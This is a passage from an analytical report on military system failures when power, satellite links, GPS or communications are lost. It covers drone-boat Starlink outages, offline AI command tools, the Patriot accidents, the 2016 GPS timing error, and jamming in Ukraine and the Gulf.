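Most planned cuts last less than a day. Air Force bases had about 240 utility outages of eight hours or more in fiscal 2018, counting water and gas as well as electricity, so long outages are common and the exercises resemble the shorter ones. The exercises reveal little about the third day of an outage, when fuel deliveries and tired staff may matter more than whether a generator starts. Tabletop exercises, in which leaders talk through a scenario, can cover days or weeks, but Marine Corps Gazette points out that they depend on someone in the room already knowing how the wiring and networks are arranged.

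Exemptions shorten or remove the test for equipment that other buildings depend on. At Fort Moore, two communications huts got their power back after one or two hours, while most of the base's units waited eight, so a battery that lasts three hours would have passed in either hut. At Camp Merrill, a smaller site in the same briefing, the planners exempted the radio towers completely, partly because local police and fire services used them. They argued that frequent storm damage already tested the equipment, which is a fair point, and that staff tested the generators every month, which is less convincing given what other bases found.

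The exercises' main limitation is that they usually cut only electricity. Satellite navigation still works, as do mobile networks and data centres outside the base. An opponent who cut the power could also jam the handheld radios that staff had switched to as a fallback. Lincoln Laboratory has added scripted events to some exercises, such as a cyberattack on control systems or the loss of a backup power plant. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force demonstrates defense-wide leadership through energy resilience readiness exercises* describes a regional exercise across three neighbouring bases in Colorado.

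Readers outside the Pentagon see mostly good news, because the detailed reports go to the bases and public affairs offices write many of the articles. But after an exercise in April 2026, the planner at Fort Stewart in Georgia told the U.S. Army (2026) that if everything had gone perfectly, nobody would have learned anything. In September 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general began reviewing whether bases in the Indo-Pacific repair the problems they find.

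### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy's problems with drone boats became public when Jeans (2026) described internal documents in the Reuters article *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. The boats look like speedboats without seats. Their operators connected to them through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

In April 2025 the Navy tested boats and flying drones together in California. Controlling so many vehicles used a lot of data, and the Starlink connection was unreliable. "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load," the Navy concluded in its safety report. It also blamed problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. Another series of tests that summer had intermittent dropouts, whose cause was not immediately clear.

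In August, Starlink went down and operators lost contact with two dozen boats off the California coast. The boats sat idle in the water, and the test stopped for almost an hour. All of them relied on Starlink, so one outage affected them all without a fault having to spread from boat to boat.

The April and August failures need different remedies. The April failure was an overload, which sending less video from each boat might have prevented and a trial with a single boat would probably have missed. The August failure had a common cause, so sending less video would not have helped. A link from another company would have, provided that it could carry traffic from two dozen boats at once. However, the faults with Silvus and Viasat equipment show that a second system on board may not work when the first one fails.

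The documents, as Jeans describes them, don't specify what the boats' software was supposed to do when the link was lost. The designers may have programmed the boats to stop, in which case the bobbing was the intended fallback. The boats may also have had no fallback and run out of instructions. Or they may have been able to continue alone, but the Navy chose not to let them. The mission would have stopped in all three cases, but the risks to human control differ. An operator who loses contact with a boat can predict what it will do if it reliably stops, but can't be sure if it has no instructions.

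Stopping is safer for a boat than for an aircraft, but a boat with its engine off in a one-knot current still drifts nearly 2 kilometres in an hour. It can also become an obstacle. In July 2025, during a different Navy test, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and jumped over its deck, Reuters reported the following month. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error. A stationary drone boat may therefore have a fault unrelated to its satellite link.

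Accounts differ on the extent of the August outage. Jeans calls it global and says it affected millions of users. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates it to 18 August and limits it to parts of North America. Reports from the day support the wider account. Combs (2025), in *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems*, cites confirmation from NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, and calls it the second outage in less than a month. it-daily (2025) reports more than 30,000 complaints in the United States, with others from Canada and elsewhere. Not every affected user would have complained, so this figure doesn't contradict Jeans's estimate of millions affected. The extent matters for planning because a fleet in another ocean could have kept operating during a regional outage but not a global one.

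One hour of outage in a year is 99.99% availability, which would comfortably meet the minimum Congress set for power on bases, but it still stopped the test. Yearly availability is therefore a poor guide for a mission that needs the link during one particular hour, especially if an opponent can influence when the outage happens.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Jeans that the military should accept the risk because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses several resilient systems. Clark's argument is strong if the boats can do something safe and useful for an hour without contact, but the Navy has not published evidence that they can.

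### Trials without satellite navigation

In 2008, the lighthouse authorities of Britain and Ireland tested the loss of satellite navigation, which the drone-boat tests did not. They arranged for GPS jamming around their own ship, the *Pole Star*, off the English coast. *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* (Grant, Williams and colleagues, 2009) reports that alarms sounded across the bridge as the ship entered the jammed area. The GPS receivers failed, and so did other systems that used GPS data: the transponder that broadcasts the ship's position to other ships, the system that holds the ship in position, the calibration of the gyrocompass and a calling function on the distress radio.

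A receiver for eLoran, a navigation system that uses powerful transmitters on land, kept working. The crew coped well, but they had known the jamming was coming. A crew taken by surprise would have had to work out why half a dozen apparently unrelated systems had failed together. Near the edge of the jammed area, some receivers gave false positions instead of no position at all.

The *Pole Star* trial is old and involved a crewed civilian ship. Muradoglu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-Assured Magnetic Navigation Achieves Positioning Accuracy Better than a Strategic-Grade INS*, tested a possible fallback for aircraft that finds position without satellites by comparing small variations in the Earth's magnetic field with a map. Their best flight ended with an error of 22 metres, or about 0.006% of the distance flown. In every airborne trial the error was at least 11 times smaller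 than that of a high-grade inertial system.

The researchers work for Q-CTRL, the company that developed the system, so an independent trial would be useful. The method also replaces only satellite positioning, not satellite timing.

### AI tools without the cloud

In March 2026 the US Marine Corps tried out AI-enabled command software at five sites as part of Project Dynamis. Marines, soldiers and special forces exchanged targeting data over a mesh network, in which each device can pass on data for the others. Maven provided the shared picture of the battlefield. DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), a Marine Corps account, reports that digitally sharing rocket flight paths cut the time needed to clear the airspace by up to 80%.

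That figure measures what the network contributes while it works. If clearing the airspace takes ten minutes by hand and two with the software, a rocket battery that planned for two minutes will fire eight minutes late when the network fails, and later still if the staff have stopped practising the manual method.

The team also worked on ways for small units to use Maven's data when communications were poor or absent. According to the Marine Corps account, the mesh ensured that connectivity was never a single point of failure, but it doesn't describe anyone cutting the connection to test this. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reported that it was hard to establish whether earlier Dynamis experiments had ever run without the cloud. In 2024, Colonel Jason Quinter, who then led the programme, called the cloud a critical requirement for linking the services'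 networks.

In July 2026 the Marines were about to evaluate software from a company called Ditto, which lets phones, radios and drones exchange data directly. Ordinarily, two phones in the same trench may have to send their messages through a distant server, and they can't communicate if the server is out of reach. Ditto says it has run experiments with US special operations units and Nordic forces, but it is describing its own product, and the Marines have not yet reported results.

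Direct connections keep the data moving, but an AI model also needs a computer to run on. The small language models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop did far worse than the best remote one. A larger portable computer might narrow the gap. Google Cloud (2025), which supplies one, says that the US Air Force took it to an exercise in Guam in July 2025 and that it can process secret data with no outside connection.

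A convincing trial would give the same unit the same task with and without the cloud, and would cut the connection without warning the staff. Observers could then record how many targets the staff got wrong and how long they took to notice that their information was out of date. They should also watch what happens when the connection returns, because two groups that have worked apart for an hour may each have assigned a weapon to the same truck.

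## Accident investigations: Patriot batteries and a GPS timing error

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, ran on rules written by engineers. It used no machine learning in 1991, when a clock error stopped a battery from engaging an Iraqi missile, or in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. These accidents are still relevant to AI-enabled systems because much of the problem was in the inputs. A trained model would have received the same wrong time and lacked the same identification codes. Patriot crews also had to supervise software that worked faster than they could check it.

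In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) objects that people who promote newer automation, such as self-driving cars, seem either unaware of older systems or convinced that the old lessons no longer apply. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. The older systems were easier to investigate, however. Auditors could trace Patriot's clock error to particular machine instructions, but when an image classifier mislabels an image, there is usually no faulty line of code to find.

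### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the attack also wounded 97 people, and the defenders fired no Patriot missiles. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the Patriot battery's computer kept time.

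Patriot's radar first searches a whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only a limited area around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the range gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing and has no target to engage.

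The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To use the count in its prediction, the computer had to convert it into seconds, which means multiplying by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The converted time therefore came out slightly short. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths and the time was wrong by 0.3433 seconds, so the error per count was

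0.3433 ÷ 3,600,000 = 0.000000095 seconds.

That is less than a ten-millionth of a second, but it accumulated for as long as the battery stayed on. Army officials told GAO that Patriot would stop tracking a Scud after about 20 hours:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Share of the shift at which tracking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres | 5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres | 40% |
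| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres | 100% |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres | 500% |

(The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the last shift would be about 575 metres. It would still be five times too large, because that ratio depends only on the running time.)

The Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. Its timing error gave the crew no warning, because the computer could not distinguish a Scud outside the range gate from the absence of one. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but the crew had no reason to do it.

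The Army had known about the fault for two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials released a software correction on 16 February. They didn't use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run, because they assumed that American crews would not run one for that long. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how many hours were too many. The battery at Dhahran had been running since about that day. The corrected software reached it on 26 February, the day after the attack.

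The fault was discovered only because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. A battery that had been on for 30 hours with no Scud overhead would have shown no sign that it could no longer intercept one.

Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports. A second battery would have been a poor backup if it ran the same software and its crew had also left it on for four days. GAO's findings explain only why the failed battery didn't fire, not whether a Patriot would have destroyed the Scud. Patriot's success rate in the Gulf War is disputed.

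### The Tornado shootdown

In 2003 Patriot had the opposite failure, reporting a missile that wasn't there. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of the British board of inquiry that reconstructed the events.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Before take-off, ground crew had checked its transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code to show that the aircraft is friendly. On the way back, the aircrew noted that its switches were set correctly, then began their descent.

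A US Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The descending Tornado matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their self-defence rules allowed, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

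Part of the trouble was that the battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had full voice and data links, so they lacked the wider picture of the aircraft around them.

The missing equipment probably also left the battery without some identification codes. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery, so Mode 4 was its only method of identification. A data link normally delivers the Mode 1 codes, according to McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. Without the link, the crew would have had to obtain the codes elsewhere and type them in.

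That method then failed for an unrelated reason. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Crews had procedures for flying without a working transponder, but could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were cut off from higher command, not that the battery chose its own targets. In the British account, the crew decided to launch. Hawley's later account suggests that the battery may already have been in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Isolation from headquarters and automatic firing are separate conditions, and a battery can be in both at once.

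### How much each cause contributed

The American and British findings differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

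The board didn't rank its factors, but it was more confident about some than others:

| Change to the events | The board's view of the effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The transponder replies in Mode 4 | It would have prevented the shootdown | The board inferred the fault from the lack of replies |
| The crew waits longer | The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft | Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real |
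| The crew sees the wider air picture | They would have been more likely to identify the aircraft as friendly | Other units may not have identified it either |
| The battery has Mode 1 codes | The accident would have been less probable | The transponder may have been dead in every mode |
| The criteria fit the known Iraqi threat | The broad criteria contributed, by an unstated amount | Narrower criteria might miss a real missile |
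| Return procedures allow for Patriot positions | The aircraft might have taken another route | The new route might have had other risks |

Dividing the blame into percentages that add up to 100 makes no sense, because more than one of these changes could have prevented the accident by itself.

The broad criteria and permissive firing rules probably deserve more weight as causes than the faulty transponder, even though the board was certain that a reply would have saved the aircraft. Transponder failures were predictable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly during the war and in many earlier exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one in 1,000 had a dead transponder, 41 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. A battery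 that treats silence as a sign of an enemy therefore needs another check before it fires.

Training made crews less likely to question the computer. The Ministry of Defence noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but the crews' training never covered the problem. He blames years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders more than the operators. The operators relied too heavily on automation, as untrained volunteers did in later experiments.

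### Whether working communications would have saved the Tornado

A better voice connection would have helped little in the final minute. McCarthy concludes that calls through the neighbouring battery took too long for headquarters to check the aircraft before the crew had to decide.

A data link could have supplied identifications automatically, for instance from a radar plane that had followed the Tornado out of Iraq. But the Defense Science Board found that air defence systems lacked the links and the shared design they needed to exchange data and match one sensor's track with another's. Even a fully equipped battery might therefore have received nothing useful about this aircraft.

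The link would probably have helped most before the engagement, by delivering the Mode 1 codes and instructions to narrow the criteria. Headquarters could also have sent those instructions by voice, and McCarthy faults it for not doing so. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1. The British board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during its mission, and a power failure could have disabled every mode.

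Working communications would therefore probably have lowered the risk, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have prevented the loss.

### The loss of the F/A-18

A Patriot battery next shot down a US Navy F/A-18, and this time an order received over a working link triggered the launch. Hawley explains that Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the sky is much emptier than the airspace Patriot covers.

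After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check a target again before a missile was fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so only the standby setting kept them from firing. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But a ready launcher in automatic mode could fire on its own, and one did, destroying the F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

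If the order had not got through, the launchers would presumably have stayed on standby. The officer had the authority and the means to control the weapons, but either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias.

In response to both shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions, repairing Mode 4, and improving information sharing between air defence systems. The board also acknowledged in its unclassified summary that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

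### What the 18% figure means

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so Hawley (2007) puts the share of mistaken engagements at 18%. This is the best-known number from these accidents, but it is a poor guide to how often Patriot units would make such mistakes in another war.

The percentage depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 missiles instead of nine and still shot down two aircraft, the share would have been about 2%, with the same number of deaths. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. Many of those sorties may never have come near a Patriot battery, so this figure could understate the risk to pilots who did fly near one.

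Eleven engagements is also a very small sample. Even if they had been independent random trials, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2% to 52%. They weren't independent, because commanders changed the procedures after the first loss and that change helped cause the second.

A real error rate would require counting the times a battery misclassified a friendly aircraft and somebody caught the mistake. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of such close calls in the 1991 war, but investigators usually open a full inquiry only after someone has died.

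### The GPS timing error of January 2016

An error in GPS can reach every force and company that uses its time. On 25 January 2016 the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite, SVN 23, launched in 1990. GPS runs on its own timescale, and the satellites broadcast a small correction that converts it to UTC, the world's official time. After the retirement, some of the satellites began to broadcast a wrong correction.

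Curry (2016), in *SVN 23*, explains that the ground software took a reference date from the oldest satellite. With that satellite gone, it fell back on January 1980, when GPS time begins, and allowed for 36 years of drift between the two timescales. At the drift rate in the faulty data, this comes to

1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 1.14 × 10⁹ seconds = 14 microseconds,

or 14 millionths of a second. The actual error was 13.0 or 13.7 microseconds, depending on how a receiver used the data, according to Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly of 25-26 January*.

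The first satellite broadcast the wrong correction at 23:26. Over the next eight hours, the operators' routine uploads spread it to 15 satellites, half of those in service. The operators didn't know about the error until users complained. The Air Force confirmed the problem at 07:49 the next morning, three minutes after the fifteenth satellite began broadcasting the wrong correction. The last satellite was broadcasting the right correction again at 13:11, almost 14 hours after the error began.

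Positions stayed accurate because receivers calculate them from GPS's own timescale. But of the about 80 timing receivers that the US standards institute NIST had data from, only about 10 were unaffected (Lombardi, 2016, *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST*). Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017) estimate in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* that many thousands of clocks were wrong.

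Receivers could have caught the error by checking the date of the faulty correction, and those that did ignored the bad data. The correction carried a reference date in May 2014, although such data normally remain valid for only six days. Kovach and colleagues also found that every user in the world could always receive at least one correct version.

A timing error that barely affects one system can disrupt another. A shift of 13.7 microseconds would have moved the range gate at Dhahran by less than 3 centimetres. But a GPS error of that size disrupted digital radio in Britain, where transmitters use GPS to stay synchronised, according to the BBC's *UK radio disturbance caused by satellite network bug*. Curry notes that a second GPS receiver at a transmitter offers no protection when the time signal itself is wrong. Lombardi noticed that comparisons between two clocks failed only when one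 clock was wrong and the other right. Radio networks were probably disrupted for the same reason. Transmitters that were all late by the same amount would have stayed in step, but some receivers accepted the error and others rejected it.

A US Coast Guard summary lists reported faults in telecommunications systems in several countries, at broadcasters in Europe, and in public-safety radios and aviation ground systems in the United States. The summary appears in *US Govt* (2016) by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS. *An update on recent GPS timing issues* (Dagle, 2016) reports that some clocks in the electricity industry also had trouble. The Air Force said it had received no reports of problems with GPS-aided munitions. Those weapons were unlikely to fail because positions remained correct, and the statement did not cover military communications networks.

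The most detailed public record of the effects on networks comes from Curry, whose company, Chronos Technology, supports users of timing equipment and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Chronos received its first alarm at 00:21, less than an hour after the error began. According to a Chronos paper cited in Inside GNSS's *BBC, Chronos Report on Lengthy Disruptions Caused by GPS Timing Problem* (2016), problems continued for two days, long after the satellites were broadcasting correct data again.

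The effects on eleven of the company's customers depended largely on their backups. One global telephone network generated nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 pieces of its equipment went into holdover because they had no other source of time. A small British transport network also lacked another source, so its local switches ran on their own unsynchronised clocks. A British mobile operator suffered no harm because all its systems had a backup feed and rubidium atomic clocks. Other operators took their backup time from another telecoms company, which protects them only if that company's time doesn't also come from GPS.

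The alarms were useful because they came from equipment that had rejected the bad signal or at least detected an anomaly. A clock that accepted the error without raising an alarm gave the wrong time.

Curry also mentions two earlier satellite failures. SVN 23's atomic clock failed on 1 January 2004 and caused a major fault in the network of the British telephone company BT. In April 2014, all the satellites in Russia's GLONASS system broadcast corrupt data for 11 hours, which caused huge position errors. That makes three significant failures in about 12 years without any enemy action. Curry was only giving examples, so the true number may be higher.

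## Jamming and lost satellite links in Ukraine and the Gulf

In early 2023, more than half of Ukraine's Excalibur shells hit their targets. Within several months, fewer than one in ten did because of Russian jamming, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. The GPS timing error of January 2016 ended within 14 hours because the satellites' operators wanted to correct it, but in a war the opponent causes the error and keeps adapting to countermeasures.

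### Guided weapons in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself. Kyiv Post explains that the crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, inertial sensors guide the shell in flight, and satellite navigation corrects their errors. If jamming blocks these corrections, the inertial error grows until the shell lands. Spoofing can steer the shell to the wrong place by supplying false corrections. DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's operational testing office, put the shell's reliability at 97% and its accuracy at better than 10 metres. The reliability figure measures how often the shell worked, not how often it hit a target in combat.

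Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a committee of the US Congress that Excalibur's "efficiency rate" fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks. He credits the figure to Jack Watling of RUSI, a London defence think tank, but describes no method. The Ukrainian assessment, which is based on direct visual observation, shows a slower fall from a lower starting point. The New York Times, in an article carried by The Japan Times (2024), reports having seen one of the confidential documents, which makes their existence more certain but does not provide a second measurement. Both accounts show a collapse in accuracy, but the six-week figure deserves less weight.

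According to the Ukrainian study, crews fired far fewer shells later in the period, and many landed unobserved. One hit in 17 shots is a rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 29%. The observed shells may also be unrepresentative. When a drone is observing, heavy jamming can drive it away as well as divert the shell, so shots fired in the worst conditions may be missing from the record.

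Jamming of satellite navigation may not explain the whole fall. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less effective, and the officials who spoke to the Post didn't know why. Russian units may have moved more often, or the target coordinates may have become less accurate.

The Post's documents and interviews cover other weapons too:

| Weapon | Reported result | Main doubt |
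|---|---|---|
| JDAM bomb, dropped from aircraft | Missed by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres within weeks of its introduction; after an upgrade and another dip, hit more than 60% of the time for much of 2023 | Upgrades and Russian countermeasures overlapped |
| Rockets from HIMARS launchers | Can miss by 15 metres or more | One official called them completely ineffective, yet Kyiv still considers them effective |
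| GBU-39 small bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hit | The documents credit its small size, which would explain escaping interception better than resisting jamming |
| The same bomb, launched from the ground | Ineffective | A US official blamed several causes for what was probably this weapon's failure, including jamming and logistics |
| Storm Shadow cruise missile | Less susceptible to jamming | No hit rate |

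Leaked US documents also suggest that Russian interference affected JDAM, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. How much an error matters depends on the target. A Ukrainian official pointed out that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the river if it is 10 metres off, while the same error might not matter against a large ammunition depot. A hit rate can therefore fall because commanders have chosen smaller targets.

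The officials told the Post they hoped publicity would bring upgrades, so they had a reason to stress failures. Their decision to stop using Excalibur is better evidence than their percentages, because it meant giving up a long-range weapon. But they also stopped because the shells needed slow calculations and programming that ordinary shells don't.

Estimates of drone losses have similar problems. *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2024) put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month in spring 2023, based on three interviews. The report says only that interference with navigation was "contributing" to these losses, though later articles often attribute all of them to jamming. Russian troops also jammed control links, took over drones and shot them down. The estimate doesn't separate drones that were meant to return from those built to crash into a target, and the loss rate can't be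 calculated without the number of flights.

Ukraine also uses interference. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Ukraine increasingly tries to make Russia's Shahed attack drones miss, because Russia launches too many to shoot down. Launches rose from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 by March 2025. A diverted drone still carries its warhead, so the defence succeeds only if the drone lands somewhere less harmful.

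### How a false position spreads

If spoofing makes a reconnaissance drone's receiver place it 300 metres east of its true position, the drone flies off course, and the error can spread to other systems. Because the software calculates a target's coordinates from the drone's position, a truck the drone observes also appears 300 metres too far east, both on the operator's screen and on the shared map. A gun crew 20 kilometres away, with no interference to its own equipment, can then hit the coordinates it was given and miss the truck.

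A second drone may not expose the error. If it receives the same false signal, it can report the truck in the same wrong place, and the two reports will seem to confirm each other. A landmark in the picture would be a better check.

Watling and Reynolds describe Strelets, a Russian system that sends detections from drones and ground sensors into digital fire control. Russian artillery can respond in about three to five minutes, which may leave little time to check the detections. In one arrangement, the information goes straight to the guns while the commander only monitors.

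### False positions in the Gulf

Merchant ships provide the clearest public view of this process. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that within 24 hours of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, ships' navigation systems placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Ships broadcast their positions to one another through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which takes each position from the ship's own satellite receiver. A ship outside the interference can therefore have its own position right but receive false positions from its neighbours. *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* (Jacobs) describes tracking maps that showed hundreds of ships bunched into near-perfect circles.

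Software can reject an obvious position error, such as a tanker on a runway, but smaller errors are harder to catch. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which warns shipping of threats, reported position offsets as well as intermittent signals, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. If a naval surveillance system combines AIS with radar, an offset of a few hundred metres could lead it to attach a tanker's name to another vessel's radar echo. Some tankers also stopped appearing on AIS, so the shared picture had gaps as well as false entries.

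Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 ships affected by interference on 28 February alone. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 over a longer period, from the start of the war to 3 March, so the two firms must have used different definitions or data. Lloyd's logged 1,735 events, typically lasting three to four hours each, or about 8 to 11 hours of interference per affected ship.

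Interference continued after the first weeks. A witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Windward had reported about the same number for June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, so the witness may have given the wrong year. The newspaper also states that 98% of the world's recorded jamming events happen in the Gulf, which is hard to reconcile with the interference in Ukraine and the Baltic unless the figure covers only ships.

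Navigation interference was only one reason ships behaved differently after the war began. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz slowed as interference spread, then nearly stopped as vessels came under attack and insurers withdrew cover. It is also unclear whether interference caused the collision of the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* near the strait in June 2025. The collision happened amid heavy interference, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

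It is also unclear who caused the interference. The National treats Iran as the main source, but no state had acknowledged responsibility when Jacobs wrote. The Insider names the Emirates and Qatar as possible sources, since jamming can protect a coast from satellite-guided weapons. Some of the false positions may therefore have been a side effect of defending the ports the ships were trying to reach.

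Much less information is public about aircraft and military users. Researchers often map interference from the signals that airliners broadcast, so an empty area on the map could mean either no interference or no aircraft. Because Iranian airspace was closed to civilian flights, one researcher used radar satellites instead.

The hearing produced evidence that armed forces depend on satellites, but not that interference had harmed them. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, said that about 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. Soldiers learn to use maps and compasses, but Tedman said no when asked whether fighting that way would be efficient and effective. The governments fighting in the Gulf don't appear to have published how often interference made their own weapons miss.

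### Starlink failures in 2022 and 2025

Both armies in Ukraine have used Starlink to carry drone video to the people directing artillery and attack drones. Russia has reportedly been able to disrupt the service on a large scale since about 2025, according to heise online. But SpaceX, or a government with influence over the company, caused the best-documented losses of the link at the front.

Jeans, citing an earlier Reuters investigation, writes that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off Starlink access in 2022 for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the order, that the cut came in late September 2022 and affected areas including Kherson. It said that Ukrainian drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX disputed the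 report's accuracy. Ukraine recaptured the area that November, so the cut may have delayed the operation without deciding its outcome.

On 24 July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's internal software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service had failed along the entire front. He later said that crews had carried out missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance.

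This outage was a clearer test of dependence than the 2022 cut because its timing was unrelated to the fighting, so any sudden change in the number of strikes that night would have been easier to attribute to the lost link. Neither side has published a count of those strikes, and Brovdi used the outage to argue for more varied communications. A night-time failure of a few hours is also weak evidence of what would happen during a week without Starlink.

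### The block on Russian terminals

A much longer interruption began in early 2026. SpaceX bans Russian use of Starlink, but Russian forces had bought terminals through third countries and fitted some to attack drones. From late 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon published videos of strikes by these drones 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. The videos show that the method could work, but not how often, because attacks that failed when the drone lost its link would not appear in videos of successful strikes.

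On 27 January a drone hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Reports that its operator controlled it through Starlink lack independent confirmation. By 31 January Ukraine had arranged for Starlink to block terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, and on 2 February its defence minister announced a list of approved terminals, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). All other terminals in the country were to lose service. The general cut-off began on 1 February, according to Moise's *Blocarea Starlink reduce capacitatea de coordonare pe front a trupelor rusești* (2026), which cites the BBC.

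The change was sudden and affected one army much more than the other, so it resembles an experiment. Reports of its effects appeared within three weeks. Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, in their most successful offensive since summer 2023. A Ukrainian drone operator told the BBC that Russia had lost half its offensive capacity. blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network* reports that Russian units complained of massive communication failures. These complaints are stronger evidence than the operator's estimate, although units that have lost ground also have a reason to blame their communications.

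Russian troops switched to radio and hurried to lay cables. A Ukrainian soldier said the radio traffic made Russian actions easier to understand. Ukraine had the same problem earlier in the war when, according to Watling and Reynolds, Russian forces appeared to decrypt its Motorola radio traffic almost in real time. A backup system can thus restore contact but expose a unit's plans.

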